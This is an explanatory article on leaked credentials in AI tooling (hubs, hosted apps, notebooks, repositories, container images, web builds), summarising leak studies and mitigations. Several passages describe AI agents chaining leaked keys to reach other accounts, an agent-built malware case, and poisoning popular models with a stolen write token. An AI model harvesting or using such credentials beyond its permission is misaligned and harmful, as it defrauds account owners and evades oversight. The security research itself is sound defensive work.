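# Exposed credentials on model hubs and rented compute, and how AI agents use them to reach other accounts

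## Credentials, model hubs and rented compute

A credential, or secret, is a piece of data, such as a password, key or token, that proves to an online service who is making a request. Programs need credentials as well as people, and AI developers handle many because their software fetches models from one company and rents processors from another. Some credentials end up where strangers can read them, in public code, shared notebooks or the workings of small web apps, and anyone who finds a working one can act as its owner. People have searched for such leaks for years. In 2026, AI agents, which are AI models that work towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, began finding them too. One documented case is a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where much of the AI field shares its models.

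### How credentials work

A person who signs in to a website usually types a password, and many services then ask for a second proof, such as a code from a phone. GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, began requiring a second proof from everyone who contributes in 2023. A program running unattended can't provide a code from a phone, so services issue access tokens, which are strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password. GitHub no longer accepts passwords when developers move code from the command line. The software still asks for a username with the token, but according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the username isn't used in the check, so the token alone identifies the caller.

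Many access tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), which sets the internet standard for these, defines a bearer token as one that any party possessing it can use in the same ways as any other possessor. The caller does not have to prove anything more, such as control of a cryptographic key. The standard requires an encrypted connection, which keeps eavesdroppers from reading a token on its way to the service, but encryption does not protect a token that its owner has pasted into a public file.

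Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, compares a token to a hotel key. A guest shows identification at the desk once and receives a key that opens the room and the guest lift, but not the service lift. Anyone who steals the key can use it, because the lock checks only the key, and a stolen token works the same way. Google uses the word "credential" only for the identification shown at the desk, but discussions of leaks usually include tokens as well, because a thief can use either.

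An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a service accepts from programs. Google Cloud's *Choosing an Authentication Method* describes a basic API key as a string that identifies a customer's project, so that the provider knows whose quota to reduce and whom to bill. Anyone who obtains the key can spend the customer's money. Some keys give wider access, such as the access keys issued by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Each has two parts, an identifier and a secret, and a program uses the secret to sign its requests. Anyone who steals both parts can sign requests too. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* warns customers that anyone given an access key might gain permanent access to the account. It also notes that the shared file where developers commonly keep these keys stores them as plain text.

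A service can use a signing key to add a digital signature to each token it issues. Other servers in the system can then check the signature without consulting a central list of valid tokens. *Microsoft hit by Storm season*, by the security company Sophos, describes a 2023 attack on Microsoft's customers. Microsoft found that the attackers' rogue tokens carried genuine signatures, which pointed to a stolen signing key. Anyone who holds such a key can make valid tokens without having to find existing ones.

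How much harm a leaked token can do depends largely on its scope, meaning the actions and resources it permits. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three roles. A read token can read every repository its owner can read, including private ones, and a write token can also change whatever the owner can change. Both also work in any organisation the owner belongs to, within the limits of the owner's membership. A fine-grained token covers only the resources its owner picks, such as a single model. GitHub similarly offers fine-grained tokens alongside its older "classic" tokens, which can open every repository the owner can. Since July 2026, Hugging Face users have also been able to start from preset bundles of permissions, which range from read-only to full access according to Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026). A fine-grained token can therefore still give broad access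 if its owner sets it up that way.

A short-lived credential expires by itself within minutes or hours, while a long-lived one works until someone cancels it. GitHub lists nine types of credential that programs can use there. The token it creates for an automated task expires when the task ends, and some others last one or eight hours. A classic personal token has no fixed end, though GitHub removes those that nobody has used for a year. AWS says that its access keys do not expire. Cancelling a credential is called revocation, and rotation means replacing it with a new one and cancelling the old one. Until the owner of a leaked Hugging Face write token revokes or rotates it, anyone who has the token can read and change the owner's private repositories.

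Programs often have their own accounts, called service accounts. Google Cloud warns that anyone who finds a service account's key can access whatever the account can. That access may be broad, because the default service account Google provides is highly privileged unless the customer changes it. Workload identity removes the need for a stored key. The running program proves its identity, typically with a signed statement from the platform it runs on, and receives a short-lived credential.

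### Where the work happens

A model hub is a site where people share models, datasets and small applications. Hugging Face is the best known, and others include Replicate and the Chinese hub ModelScope. Hugging Face issues the access tokens just described, which developers use to download restricted models, upload new ones and start paid computing.

Hubs also host apps for their users. A hosted app, which Hugging Face calls a Space, puts a model behind a web page so that visitors can try it without their own hardware. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) counted more than 930,000 public apps on Hugging Face at the end of 2025, about 25,000 on Replicate and 8,000 on ModelScope, and found thousands that leaked credentials. For a private app, the hub issues a temporary token that lets an authorised browser open it. But hosted apps mostly hold credentials issued by other services,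 such as database passwords and tokens for outside companies. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* tells developers to enter these on a settings page instead of putting them in the code. The page accepts "variables", which anyone can read, and "secrets", which are private and can't be viewed again once saved, even on the settings page. The running app still needs the secret's value, so Hugging Face and ModelScope pass it as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts, and Replicate sends it with the request.

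Model hubs differ in who pays for a hosted app. Gu and colleagues report that ModelScope charges the developer, Replicate charges the visitor, and Hugging Face charges the developer unless the app asks visitors to pay. On Hugging Face, a basic machine is free, and rates go up to $23.50 an hour for a machine with eight large graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

Much early work happens in notebooks, documents that combine text, code and results and whose code can be run one piece at a time. Google Colab is a popular notebook service. Users sign in with a Google account and can use a modest machine for free or pay for time on faster ones. Colab has a panel for storing keys to services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and the data-science site Kaggle. According to the software firm Thinktecture, only the user and the notebooks the user selects can read these keys.

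Finished code usually goes to a repository on a site like GitHub. GitHub issues nine types of credential and also stores secrets for two services that run a project's code. Actions carries out automated tasks such as tests, and Codespaces provides a development machine in the cloud. Standard machines for Actions are free for public projects. Private projects get a monthly allowance, and the account owner pays for any use above it.

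Users tend to run larger jobs and store data in a general cloud account with a company such as AWS or Google. These companies issue access keys, service account keys and temporary credentials, and they sell secure storage for passwords to databases and other services. The account holder pays for anything started with their credentials, no matter who uses them.

With serverless compute, the customer submits code and the provider supplies and manages the machines on demand. Hugging Face sells this as Jobs. Its *Pricing and Billing* lists rates from one cent an hour to $40 an hour for eight Nvidia H200 processors. Hugging Face charges by the minute and bills either a user or an organisation. A job stops after 30 minutes unless the person who starts it sets a longer limit. Modal, which also sells serverless compute, bills the customer's shared workspace. It issues tokens to "service users", its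 name for service accounts. Modal's *Service Users* says that these start with no access, whereas a human member of a workspace can by default deploy code in all its environments. Modal also stores credentials for other services and passes them to the customer's code as it runs. Modal's *Secrets* describes ready-made forms for Hugging Face, the experiment tracker Weights & Biases, and two common databases.

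### Why credentials scatter

Nearly every one of these services stores keys to some of the others because, as the compute provider fal's *Secrets* explains, most AI applications need credentials to call external services. A project that downloads a restricted model from a hub, reads data from a cloud account and logs its results with a tracking company needs at least three credentials.

Hugging Face (2026) published a worked example in June. Its developers built a small hosted app to run the automatic tests for Trackio, one of the company's software libraries, on rented machines instead of GitHub's. GitHub notifies the app whenever a test is waiting. The app checks that the notice is genuine, obtains a short-lived token that lets only one machine register with GitHub, and starts a paid job, which runs the test and shuts down. A test on a GPU took 45 seconds and cost less than a cent. Although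 the registration token is short-lived, the app must permanently store credentials for GitHub, the secret that authenticates the notices, and a Hugging Face token that can start jobs at the owner's expense. The instructions for other teams begin with copying the app, so each team that follows them creates its own store of such credentials.

Researchers also often share work before anyone has tidied it. The University of Georgia's guide *Google Colab* describes how an author can share a notebook with a few clicks and let others view, comment on or edit it. Sharing a notebook also shares any key typed into its code, though not keys stored in the secrets panel. Similarly, when someone duplicates a public Space, Hugging Face copies its variables but not its secrets, so a token that a developer saved as a variable instead of a secret ends up in every copy. Private repositories can expose credentials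 too, because they can gain new members or become public later. GitHub's *Keeping your API credentials secure* advises against putting unencrypted credentials in any repository, even a private one.

Hugging Face's *Schedule Jobs* shows how to repeat a task every week, every hour or every five minutes. These jobs run unattended, so no one is there to enter a code from a phone, and a job will fail if its token expires or lacks a permission. This gives developers a reason to create long-lived tokens with more permissions than the job needs. Modal describes its service users' tokens as long-lived and makes an expiry date optional. GitHub's fine-grained tokens are safer than its classic ones, but they can't work across several organisations at once or contribute to a public project that the token's owner has not joined, so developers use classic tokens for those tasks.

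Working with an agent can create more copies of a key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key that a user pastes into an agent's prompt can pass into the conversation history, the logs, the agent's long-term memory, the code the agent writes and the error messages that come back. The paper models what can happen and doesn't measure how often it does. Kenney, Ahmadi and their colleagues work for Corvic, which has a product that keeps keys away from agents. Still, the model doesn't depend on unusual assumptions, because those systems are meant to retain text and a key is text.

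### From one account to the next

Because services store each other's keys, a leak at one can give access to another. Security specialists call this lateral movement, which means using access to one account or machine to get into others.

A developer might leave a Hugging Face write token in a shared notebook and also run a hosted app that saves its results to AWS storage. The app's AWS access key is stored among its secrets, as Hugging Face recommends. A stranger who finds the token can change the developer's repositories, including the app. Because the app receives the AWS key whenever it runs, the stranger can then get the key and do whatever it permits in the cloud account, even though the developer never published it.

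Several ordinary choices would have limited the damage. A read token would have let the stranger view the app's code but not change it, and the code does not contain the secret. An AWS key that could only add files to one folder would have been of little use. If the app had used workload identity, it would have had no permanent key to steal. The stranger could still have used the app's access while controlling the app, but could have taken at most a credential that soon expired.

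A person can do all of this without AI, but it takes patience. Someone who finds a token has to work out which service issued it, what it permits and what else they can reach from there, and most of these leads go nowhere. People get bored or run out of time, whereas an agent can in principle read every file it has access to, notice that a line in one belongs with an account named in another, and keep trying different routes after hundreds of failures. It may not have to search for a first credential, since developers often run agents on machines that store the developers' own keys. An agent cannot expand a credential's permissions, so if it has a read-only token, it has to find another credential or a flaw in the service to do more than read.

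## Tokens exposed on model hubs

Researchers have been counting exposed credentials on model hubs since 2023. The largest count is more than a hundred times the smallest, mainly because the researchers searched different material. The counts also differ because some researchers tried each credential with the service that issued it, while others counted any string that looked like a credential.

### The 2023 search

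*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the security company Lasso searched public files on Hugging Face and GitHub in November 2023 for strings in the format of a Hugging Face access token. Many such strings no longer work, so Lasso submitted each one to Hugging Face's identity check. The reply shows whether a token is valid, who owns it, which organisations the owner belongs to and what the token permits.

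Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave it access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of these could change an organisation's repositories. Every token in the count worked when Lasso tried it, so the count is a reliable minimum. It is of little use for judging how common leaks were, because Lanyado gives no total to compare it with.

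Lasso also used some of the tokens it had checked. It created an empty model repository inside Meta's Llama organisation to prove that it could, and it downloaded a private Microsoft model with an organisation token, an older type that belonged to an organisation instead of a person. Hugging Face had already withdrawn these tokens and they could no longer change anything, but Lasso found that they could still read private models. Hugging Face fixed this after Lasso reported it. Meta, Google, Microsoft and others revoked their exposed tokens on the day they heard.

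Lanyado criticised Hugging Face for not acting on exposed tokens and urged it to scan for them constantly and either revoke them or warn their owners. GitHub already revoked several kinds of its own tokens when they appeared in public code. By August 2024, Hugging Face was scanning every repository and emailing the owners of working secrets, according to its *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024).

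### What write access to a popular model allows

Lasso had write access to the organisations behind Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, all of which had models with millions of downloads. Someone with write access could replace a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, with a version trained to give wrong answers on certain subjects, for example. Programs usually fetch a model from the hub by name, so the next people to download it would receive the altered version from an account they trust. People who already had a copy, or whose program downloads a fixed version, would be safe until they updated to the altered one.

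Lasso could also change 14 datasets, each downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month. Altering one could affect models that other people later train on it.

A model repository can contain code as well as weights, and some model file formats can hold instructions that run when a program opens the file. A malicious repository can therefore steal credentials from the machine that loads it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack of this kind that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. The attacker published the fake models from a new account. With a stolen write token, the attacker could have published the same files under a well-known name, and each credential the files collected could have given access to another account.

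None of the hub studies reports that anyone used a leaked token to tamper with a popular model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps after the July 2026 intrusion. Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and for dangerous code in model files, but these scans are not designed to detect retrained weights. Developers can sign their changes with a separate cryptographic key. A thief who has only the access token can't produce that signature, but this helps only if the people downloading the model check for it.

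Many of the tokens Lasso found gave write access to everything their owners could change. A write token restricted to one repository would have limited the damage to that repository.

### The 2024 access to stored secrets

The tokens Lasso found were in files that their owners had made public, but in 2024 an intruder may also have reached credentials that developers had stored on Hugging Face's settings pages, as the company recommends. On May 31, Hugging Face told customers that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its hosted apps platform. According to SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*, the company said that "a subset of Spaces' secrets" might have been accessed.

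Hugging Face revoked the Hugging Face tokens among those secrets and emailed the affected users. It could not revoke database passwords or other companies' keys, so it advised users to replace any key or token they had stored. Little was public about the scale of the attack, as the headline of TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reflects. Hugging Face brought in outside investigators and law enforcement, according to the summary in OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024).

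SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* lists the changes Hugging Face made after the leak. The company removed organisation tokens, partly because it is hard to trace who has used a shared token. It also began protecting app secrets with a key management service, which can keep encryption keys apart from the data so that a thief who copies the stored secrets can't read them. Fine-grained tokens had become the default, and Hugging Face said it would retire the classic read and write tokens "in the near future". More than two years later, its token guide still offers both classic types.

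### Credentials inside hosted apps

Gu and colleagues' study of hosted apps is the broadest look at what developers leave inside their apps. Between September 2024 and December 2025, they collected 972,546 public apps from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. They downloaded any public source code, along with container images, which package an app with all the files it needs to run. They obtained images for 76% of the Hugging Face apps. Replicate has no public code repositories, so they used only images there.

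Gu and colleagues first looked for hard-coded credentials, which developers write directly into files. They ran an existing secret scanner over every text file and found 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 apps, or about one app in 200. The most common were RSA private keys (662), which can identify a server or its user, followed by keys for Alibaba's cloud service (145) and Hugging Face (125). The rest included keys for GitHub, OpenAI and the messaging service Telegram. Unlike Lasso, they do not report how many of the credentials still worked.

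Most of the tokens were in source code, including 2,934 in the code of Hugging Face apps. Hugging Face was already scanning uploads for secrets during this period, and Gu and colleagues conclude that its scanner misses many. Some of these tokens may instead have been invalid, since Hugging Face emails owners only about credentials it has confirmed to work. Owners can also ignore the email, so the scanner may have detected other tokens that were never removed.

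Several hundred more tokens were in container images, where they can spread without anyone noticing. Developers often build an app on top of an existing image and copy any credential inside it. An official Replicate app had a token for Replicate's own Hugging Face account in its image, and the same token turned up in the images of 76 other apps. Replicate could have caught the token by scanning the image before publishing it, or kept it out of the image by supplying it only when the app ran.

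### Secrets that reached public logs

The study found 936 apps whose code appeared to write secrets into a log, the running record a program keeps of its own activity. The developers had stored their credentials as secrets, as Hugging Face advises. Developers often print values to the log while fixing a bug and forget to remove the code that does so.

Gu and colleagues found that any user could obtain the logs of a public Hugging Face app, even though the site shows the button for opening them only to the app's developers. ModelScope lets only administrators read logs. On Replicate, other people could read a task's logs only if they knew its long random identifier. Gu and colleagues checked 3,772 Replicate apps with available logs and confirmed no leaked secrets.

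GitHub Actions hides stored secrets that appear in logs, but Hugging Face hid only its own tokens. The most common exposed secrets were keys for language-model services, cloud credentials and database passwords. A thief could have used these to run models at the developer's expense or to read stored data, depending on what each one permitted.

The 936 apps are those that the researchers' software flagged, and most were false alarms. The software traced each secret through the code to see whether it could reach a log. The researchers checked 500 of the flagged apps by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, or 18.8%. If the rest leaked at the same rate, about 176 of the 936 apps had leaked a secret. In many of the false alarms, the app logged only the first few characters of a key. In others, it logged the whole key only when a request failed, so a few of these apps could still leak one.

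The software also missed some leaks. The researchers checked 100 especially risky apps that it had not flagged and found leaks in two. They infer that it misses few overall, since leaks should be rarer in less risky apps. But 30,876 apps used secrets and wrote to a log. If the software missed a leak in only one in 200 of those, that would add about 150 apps. The true total could therefore be well above the 176 it caught, though still a small share of the 132,853 Hugging Face apps that use secrets.

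Apps can also expose credentials that their visitors type in. Gu and colleagues found 138 apps whose code would log such credentials, including OpenAI keys. They used a language model to classify each input box by its name and label, so the figure is an estimate based on what the apps ask for, not a count of keys found in logs.

Logs can also contain temporary tokens that give access to an app. Hugging Face's development mode lets developers edit a running app through the browser. Of the 1,807 public apps with this mode switched on, 15 had logged tokens that would have let someone else change the code and read the secrets.

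A security flaw in an app can expose its secrets even if they are kept out of logs, because someone who can run commands inside the app can read them. Gu and colleagues flagged 1,442 places where an app might run a visitor's text as a command, checked 300 of them by hand and confirmed 83. Giving each key narrow permissions would limit the harm from these flaws as well as from secrets leaked in logs.

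The researchers recommend that hubs hide all stored secrets in logs and stop showing logs to people with only read access. Hugging Face fixed several of the problems they reported, but it had not fixed the public logs when the researchers wrote.

### Tokens that outlive a change of owner

The temporary token that opens a private app on Hugging Face lasts 24 hours. The server checks the token's signature and expiry time but has no list of cancelled tokens. Hugging Face also lets new users take the names of deleted accounts. Gu and colleagues found that, as a result, a token issued for the first owner's app could still open a private app that a new owner had created under the same name.

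The new owner could not have prevented this by choosing better settings, because the old token was valid before the new app existed. Gu and colleagues do not report that anyone has exploited this flaw. They recommend that hubs restrict the reuse of names and find a way to revoke these tokens. Shorter token lifetimes would also reduce the risk, but not eliminate it.

### Live credentials in training data

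Hubs also share datasets, many of which contain automatically collected code and web pages. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey describes how Truffle Security, a company that makes a secret scanner, tried to search every public dataset on Hugging Face. The company scanned 187 million files from about 815,000 datasets and tested the credentials it found with the services that had issued them. It found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The scan did not finish cleanly for about 145,000 of the datasets, so it may have missed some credentials.

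Truffle Security has a commercial interest in showing that leaks are common, but it tested each credential, which makes the count hard to inflate. Its staff did less with the credentials than Lasso had. They confirmed that the credentials worked and looked at details such as the size of a database, without reading or changing the contents. The table shows some of the main types of credential.

| Type of credential | Number that worked | What they opened |
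|---|---|---|
| Keys for AI model services | 11,496 | Use of paid models at the owner's expense |
| Database logins | 8,594 | Mostly small databases, but 94 held more than 1 GB |
| Google service account keys | 8,557 | 3,811 cloud projects |
| Slack tokens and Mailgun keys | 5,885 | Company chat workspaces and email sending |
| AWS keys | 3,343 | Cloud accounts; 907 keys could list stored data |
| Hugging Face tokens | 787 | 237 had write access and 70 could administer an organisation |
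| GitHub personal tokens | 349 | 223 could change code and 110 could publish software packages |
| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Uploading of container images |

Many of these credentials gave access to nothing valuable. Judging by their names, most of the databases probably belonged to tutorials and side projects, and the typical MongoDB database held only 2.8 MB. A few credentials were far more serious. One gave access to 393 GB of personal information, which Ayrey estimates covers about 3.7% of the world's population. Another was a GitHub token belonging to the founder of a registry of tools for AI agents.

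Most people whose credentials appeared in a dataset had not uploaded anything to it. Truffle Security traced about 700 Hugging Face tokens to other places on the web and 63 to the people who had published the data. These publishers had usually uploaded a notebook, temporary file or backup containing the token they used for uploading. One was the head of product at an AI infrastructure company, whose token could change everything in the account, while a token limited to the one dataset would have exposed much less.

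Credentials also spread when people copy data from one dataset to another. About 44% of the working credentials appeared in more than one dataset, and 19,380 appeared in at least ten. One key for Infura, a blockchain service, first appeared in a conversation with ChatGPT. A public collection of chat logs included that conversation, and the key eventually reached 1,131 datasets. Deleting the key from one dataset would leave the other copies usable until the key was revoked.

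An earlier Truffle Security scan found nearly 12,000 secrets in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset*. The company's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) covers code from 224 million public repositories, collected for training language models, and reports that 543,699 credentials in it still worked in July 2026. New datasets built from public code will continue to include working credentials while so many remain there.

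### AI companies' own leaks

Experienced AI developers leak credentials too. For its *Exposure Report*, the security company Wiz checked the 50 private AI companies on a Forbes list, except for a few with no presence on GitHub, and found confirmed leaks at 65% of those it checked. It searched more places than most scanners do, including old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories and the personal repositories of people who appeared to work for the companies. Wiz found a leak at one company with no public repositories by checking the accounts of its 14 members.

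The 65% figure includes companies with one minor leak as well as companies with many serious ones, so it doesn't show how much was at risk. Some leaks were clearly serious. A Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of one company's repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. At the same company, employees' keys for the experiment tracker Weights & Biases exposed the training data for many private models. If the company had used a separate token for each project, the leaked token would have exposed fewer models, but the company would still have had to revoke it because deleting the copy had not removed the token from GitHub.

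### What Hugging Face does about leaks now

When someone uploads files to Hugging Face, it runs Truffle Security's scanner on each new or changed file, according to Leon's *TruffleHog Partners With Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets*. The scanner recognises credentials from many services and tests whether they work. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* says that owners receive an email only about credentials that pass the test, and can turn these emails off. It adds that a working credential can fail the test because of a problem such as a network error.

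Hugging Face automatically cancels its own tokens when they appear in a public repository owned by an organisation on its Enterprise plan. Most other users have to act on the email themselves. Ayrey says many do not, and that this is a big part of why so many credentials in the datasets still worked.

Organisations can also control which tokens can access their repositories, but only on paid plans. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes settings that reject classic tokens or require an administrator to approve each fine-grained one. The default setting accepts both types without approval. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can block a particular token, though it still works outside their organisation.

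Anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token can now have the company cancel it completely, even without any rights over the owner's account. Hugging Face gives the same reply whether or not the token was real, so a thief can't use the service to find out which tokens work. The owner receives an email and has to create a new token. The service covers only Hugging Face's own tokens, which accounted for 787 of the 221,303 working credentials in the dataset scan.

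## Secrets in notebooks, code repositories and agent configuration

AI developers keep much of their work outside model hubs, in notebooks, code repositories, container images and their agents' settings files. Any of these can still hold a copy of a credential after its owner has deleted the copy they could see. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding secrets, gives the largest count of such leaks. Academic researchers have published smaller counts, some of which include only credentials that worked.

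### Notebooks

*Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) describes how Jupyter, a widely used type of notebook, saves the output of each piece of code, including printed text, in the same file as the code. A developer can therefore keep a key out of the code and still publish it in the output. Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* shows a notebook whose author correctly loaded an Azure OpenAI key from outside the code but then printed the settings, including the key. Typing a variable's name on its own has the same effect, as do some functions that display a program's settings. Deleting the print command doesn't remove the key, because the old output stays in the file until the author clears it or reruns that code.

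Wiz spent a month scanning thousands of public repositories and found hundreds of working secrets. Notebooks contained more of them than any other type of file, most often Hugging Face tokens, followed by keys for Azure OpenAI and Weights & Biases. One secret, which Wiz reported to Microsoft, could have exposed sensitive personnel data. Wiz says the scan was not systematic, and it did not fully disclose how it chose the repositories, so the results can't show how common leaks are in notebooks generally.

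Other evidence on notebooks is thin. In *I scanned 5000 random Jupyter Notebooks from GitHub*, the maker of a scanning tool reports 26 keys in recognisable formats, including ten Hugging Face tokens and nine OpenAI keys. Two were AWS keys that no longer worked, and the author reports no tests of the others. In *On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (2023), an automatic code checker gave 347 warnings about possible passwords in notebook code, but these warnings don't establish that the passwords are real.

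*Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) reported no security issues in notebook documents, but it studied how developers fix bugs and did not scan the notebooks for secrets. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) discusses "data leakage", but uses the term for test data that slips into a model's training. Neither paper gives a reliable rate of working credentials in public notebooks.

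Clearing the outputs before sharing a notebook would prevent many of these leaks, and a token that can only read one model would limit the damage from the rest.

### Code repositories

Git, the software that GitHub is built on, records each set of changes as a commit and keeps the earlier versions. If a developer deletes a key from a file, the key remains in the earlier commit, where anyone with access to the repository can read it. The developer can rewrite the history to remove the key, but can't remove it from copies other people have already made. *Pushed by Accident* (2022) mentions that GitHub itself once published one of its own private server keys in a public repository. GitHub replaced the key, which made every copy of the old one useless.

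GitGuardian, which scans new public commits on GitHub, detected 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Its software recognised 55% of these as credentials for a specific service, usually from their format. It identified the rest, such as passwords and private keys, from how random the string looked and the text around it. A machine-learning filter removes strings that only resemble secrets.

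GitGuardian checks validity for the types of secret that cause the most false alarms, but counts secrets with a distinctive format without this check, so its total can include credentials that owners had already revoked. Kenney and colleagues called the previous year's figure a vendor measurement, not a census, because it depends on what the software can recognise and how the company defines a secret.

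The 34% rise depends on a change of method. GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, which would make the rise about 21%. It later rescanned commits back to 2021 with a better filter, and a 34% rise implies a revised 2024 figure of about 21.4 million. On either figure, secrets grew more slowly than public commits, which rose 43% to 1.94 billion. The average commit therefore contained fewer secrets, and the total grew because people published much more code.

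Secrets for AI services rose faster, by 81% to 1,275,105, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Some of this rise may come from better detection. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and says its software might previously have classed some of the same secrets as generic. Rescanning earlier years with the new detectors would correct for this, but GitGuardian describes its rescan mainly as a way to remove false alarms.

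GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian suggests that developers take less care when they expect only colleagues to see their code, but the two groups probably differ in other ways too. GitGuardian can scan only the internal repositories that organisations open to it, while public GitHub includes many small hobby projects that need no credentials. GitHub also blocks some common types of credential before they become public. Even so, an intruder who gets into a company's private code has a good chance of finding more credentials there.

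### AI-assisted commits

GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It identified the Claude Code commits by a line naming Claude as co-author, which the tool adds by default. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7.79 million commits with this line, by 185,517 people, over 13 months. Identifying commits this way misses those from which users removed the line, and the 1.5% baseline includes code written with other AI tools.

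GitGuardian presents the 1.5% as the share of commits that contain a secret, but it equals the number of secrets divided by the number of commits, so a commit with ten secrets would count ten times. The 3.2% is also higher than any of GitGuardian's monthly figures for Claude Code, which peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. By December, when people made 2.16 million commits with Claude Code, the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for human commits. The annual and monthly figures must be based on different counts, and the monthly ones suggest a smaller gap over the whole year.

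Part of the gap is due to commit size. From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones, so each had more lines that could contain a secret. If they also leaked secrets twice as often, the rate per line was about the same.

Other research also finds that agents make larger commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared 41 commits by the agent OpenHands with 58 human commits from the same projects. The agent's commits added a median of 52 lines, while the human commits added 28. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tested programs that try to distinguish agent commits from human ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one program scored 0.786 for Claude Code, but only 0.543 when the commits were of similar size and came from the same project and month. Size therefore accounts for much of the measurable difference between agent and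 human commits.

GitGuardian links the fall in Claude Code's leak rate to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. But the rate had already peaked in August, and GitGuardian says human and AI-assisted commits had become similar in length by the end of the year. It also says Claude Code's commits remained larger. GitGuardian did not compare the same developers or projects with and without Claude Code, and people who use the agent may have less experience or build more software that needs API keys.

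*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) used automatic analysis to look for hard-coded credentials in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The analysis flagged 0.9% of pull requests from coding agents overall and 2.2% of those from people. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Code but 0.5% for Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The analysis did not check whether the flagged credentials were real, so some will be false alarms.

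Claude Code had a higher leak rate than humans in both comparisons, but this doesn't show that AI assistants in general leak more. GitGuardian warns against reading its result as "a simple tool failure", since developers decide what to accept and publish.

### Container images

A container image consists of layers, each of which records changes to the files in the layers below it. If one layer adds a file containing a key and a later layer deletes that file, a program running in the container can't read it, but anyone who downloads the image still receives the earlier layer with the key inside.

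GitGuardian searched for GitLab code-hosting servers and container image registries that organisations had left open to the internet without a login. It found about 57,000 secrets on the GitLab servers, of which 12% worked, and about 23,000 in the container images, of which 15% worked. In total, roughly 10,000 secrets worked.

The difference was larger for some types of credential. For code-hosting services, 40% of the credentials found in images worked, compared with 2% of those found on GitLab. For cloud credentials, the figures were 60% and 47%. GitGuardian found that secrets were more likely to work the closer they were to software in active use. A few weeks after the scan, about 18% of the registries were no longer open, but some of the credentials found in them still worked. As with Replicate's leaked token, supplying the credentials only when the program runs would have kept them out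 of the images.

### Environment files and web applications

Many developers keep keys in an environment file, a list of settings that a program reads when it starts, and leave that file out of the repository. This works for a program on the developer's own server. But a web application also has code that runs in each visitor's browser, and the tool that packages this code can copy keys from the environment file into it. Every visitor then downloads those keys, even though they aren't in the repository.

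In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched for such keys in pages recorded from about 10 million websites in September 2025. A scanner flagged about 2 million possible credentials for 14 services, but only 1,748 worked when the researchers tested them with those services. These appeared on 9,804 websites because some sites shared a script that contained the same key. Most of the false alarms were strings that resembled GitHub tokens, and others were real keys that their owners had already revoked. GitGuardian's filter would probably remove many of the lookalike strings, but the results show that an untested count can be a poor guide to how many credentials work.

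The working credentials included 283 for AWS, 277 for the payment company Stripe, 181 for OpenAI and 119 for GitHub. Together, the GitHub tokens gave write access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private, and one token alone gave access to 3,496. Another belonged to a developer of software for radio transmitters used in drones and toys. The developer told the researchers that the token could only read public repositories, which would have made it nearly useless to a thief, but then checked and found that it had full access.

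Files packaged by common build tools contained 62% of the JavaScript leaks. Forty site owners explained what had gone wrong. Some had relied on their build tool to include only settings whose names start with a certain prefix, but another tool had overridden that rule. One had mistakenly added "public" to a private token's name. Several owners believed their keys were safe to publish, and some of them did not know how much access the keys gave. Many owners removed a key from the page without revoking it.

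*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) found working credentials in 113 of about 2,000 web applications at one organisation. The organisation's scanners had missed these because the build process inserted the keys after the code was scanned. Sixteen of the applications encrypted their settings but sent the browser the decryption key as well.

In 63 of the 113, a single file contained everything needed to sign in to Microsoft's cloud identity service as the application. Gorijala examined two cases further and found that the application could read any user's data, though it needed only the signed-in user's. Keeping the credential on a server that forwards the browser's requests would have avoided sending it to visitors. The 5.65% rate comes from one organisation that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, and it may not hold elsewhere.

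### Files that connect agents to tools

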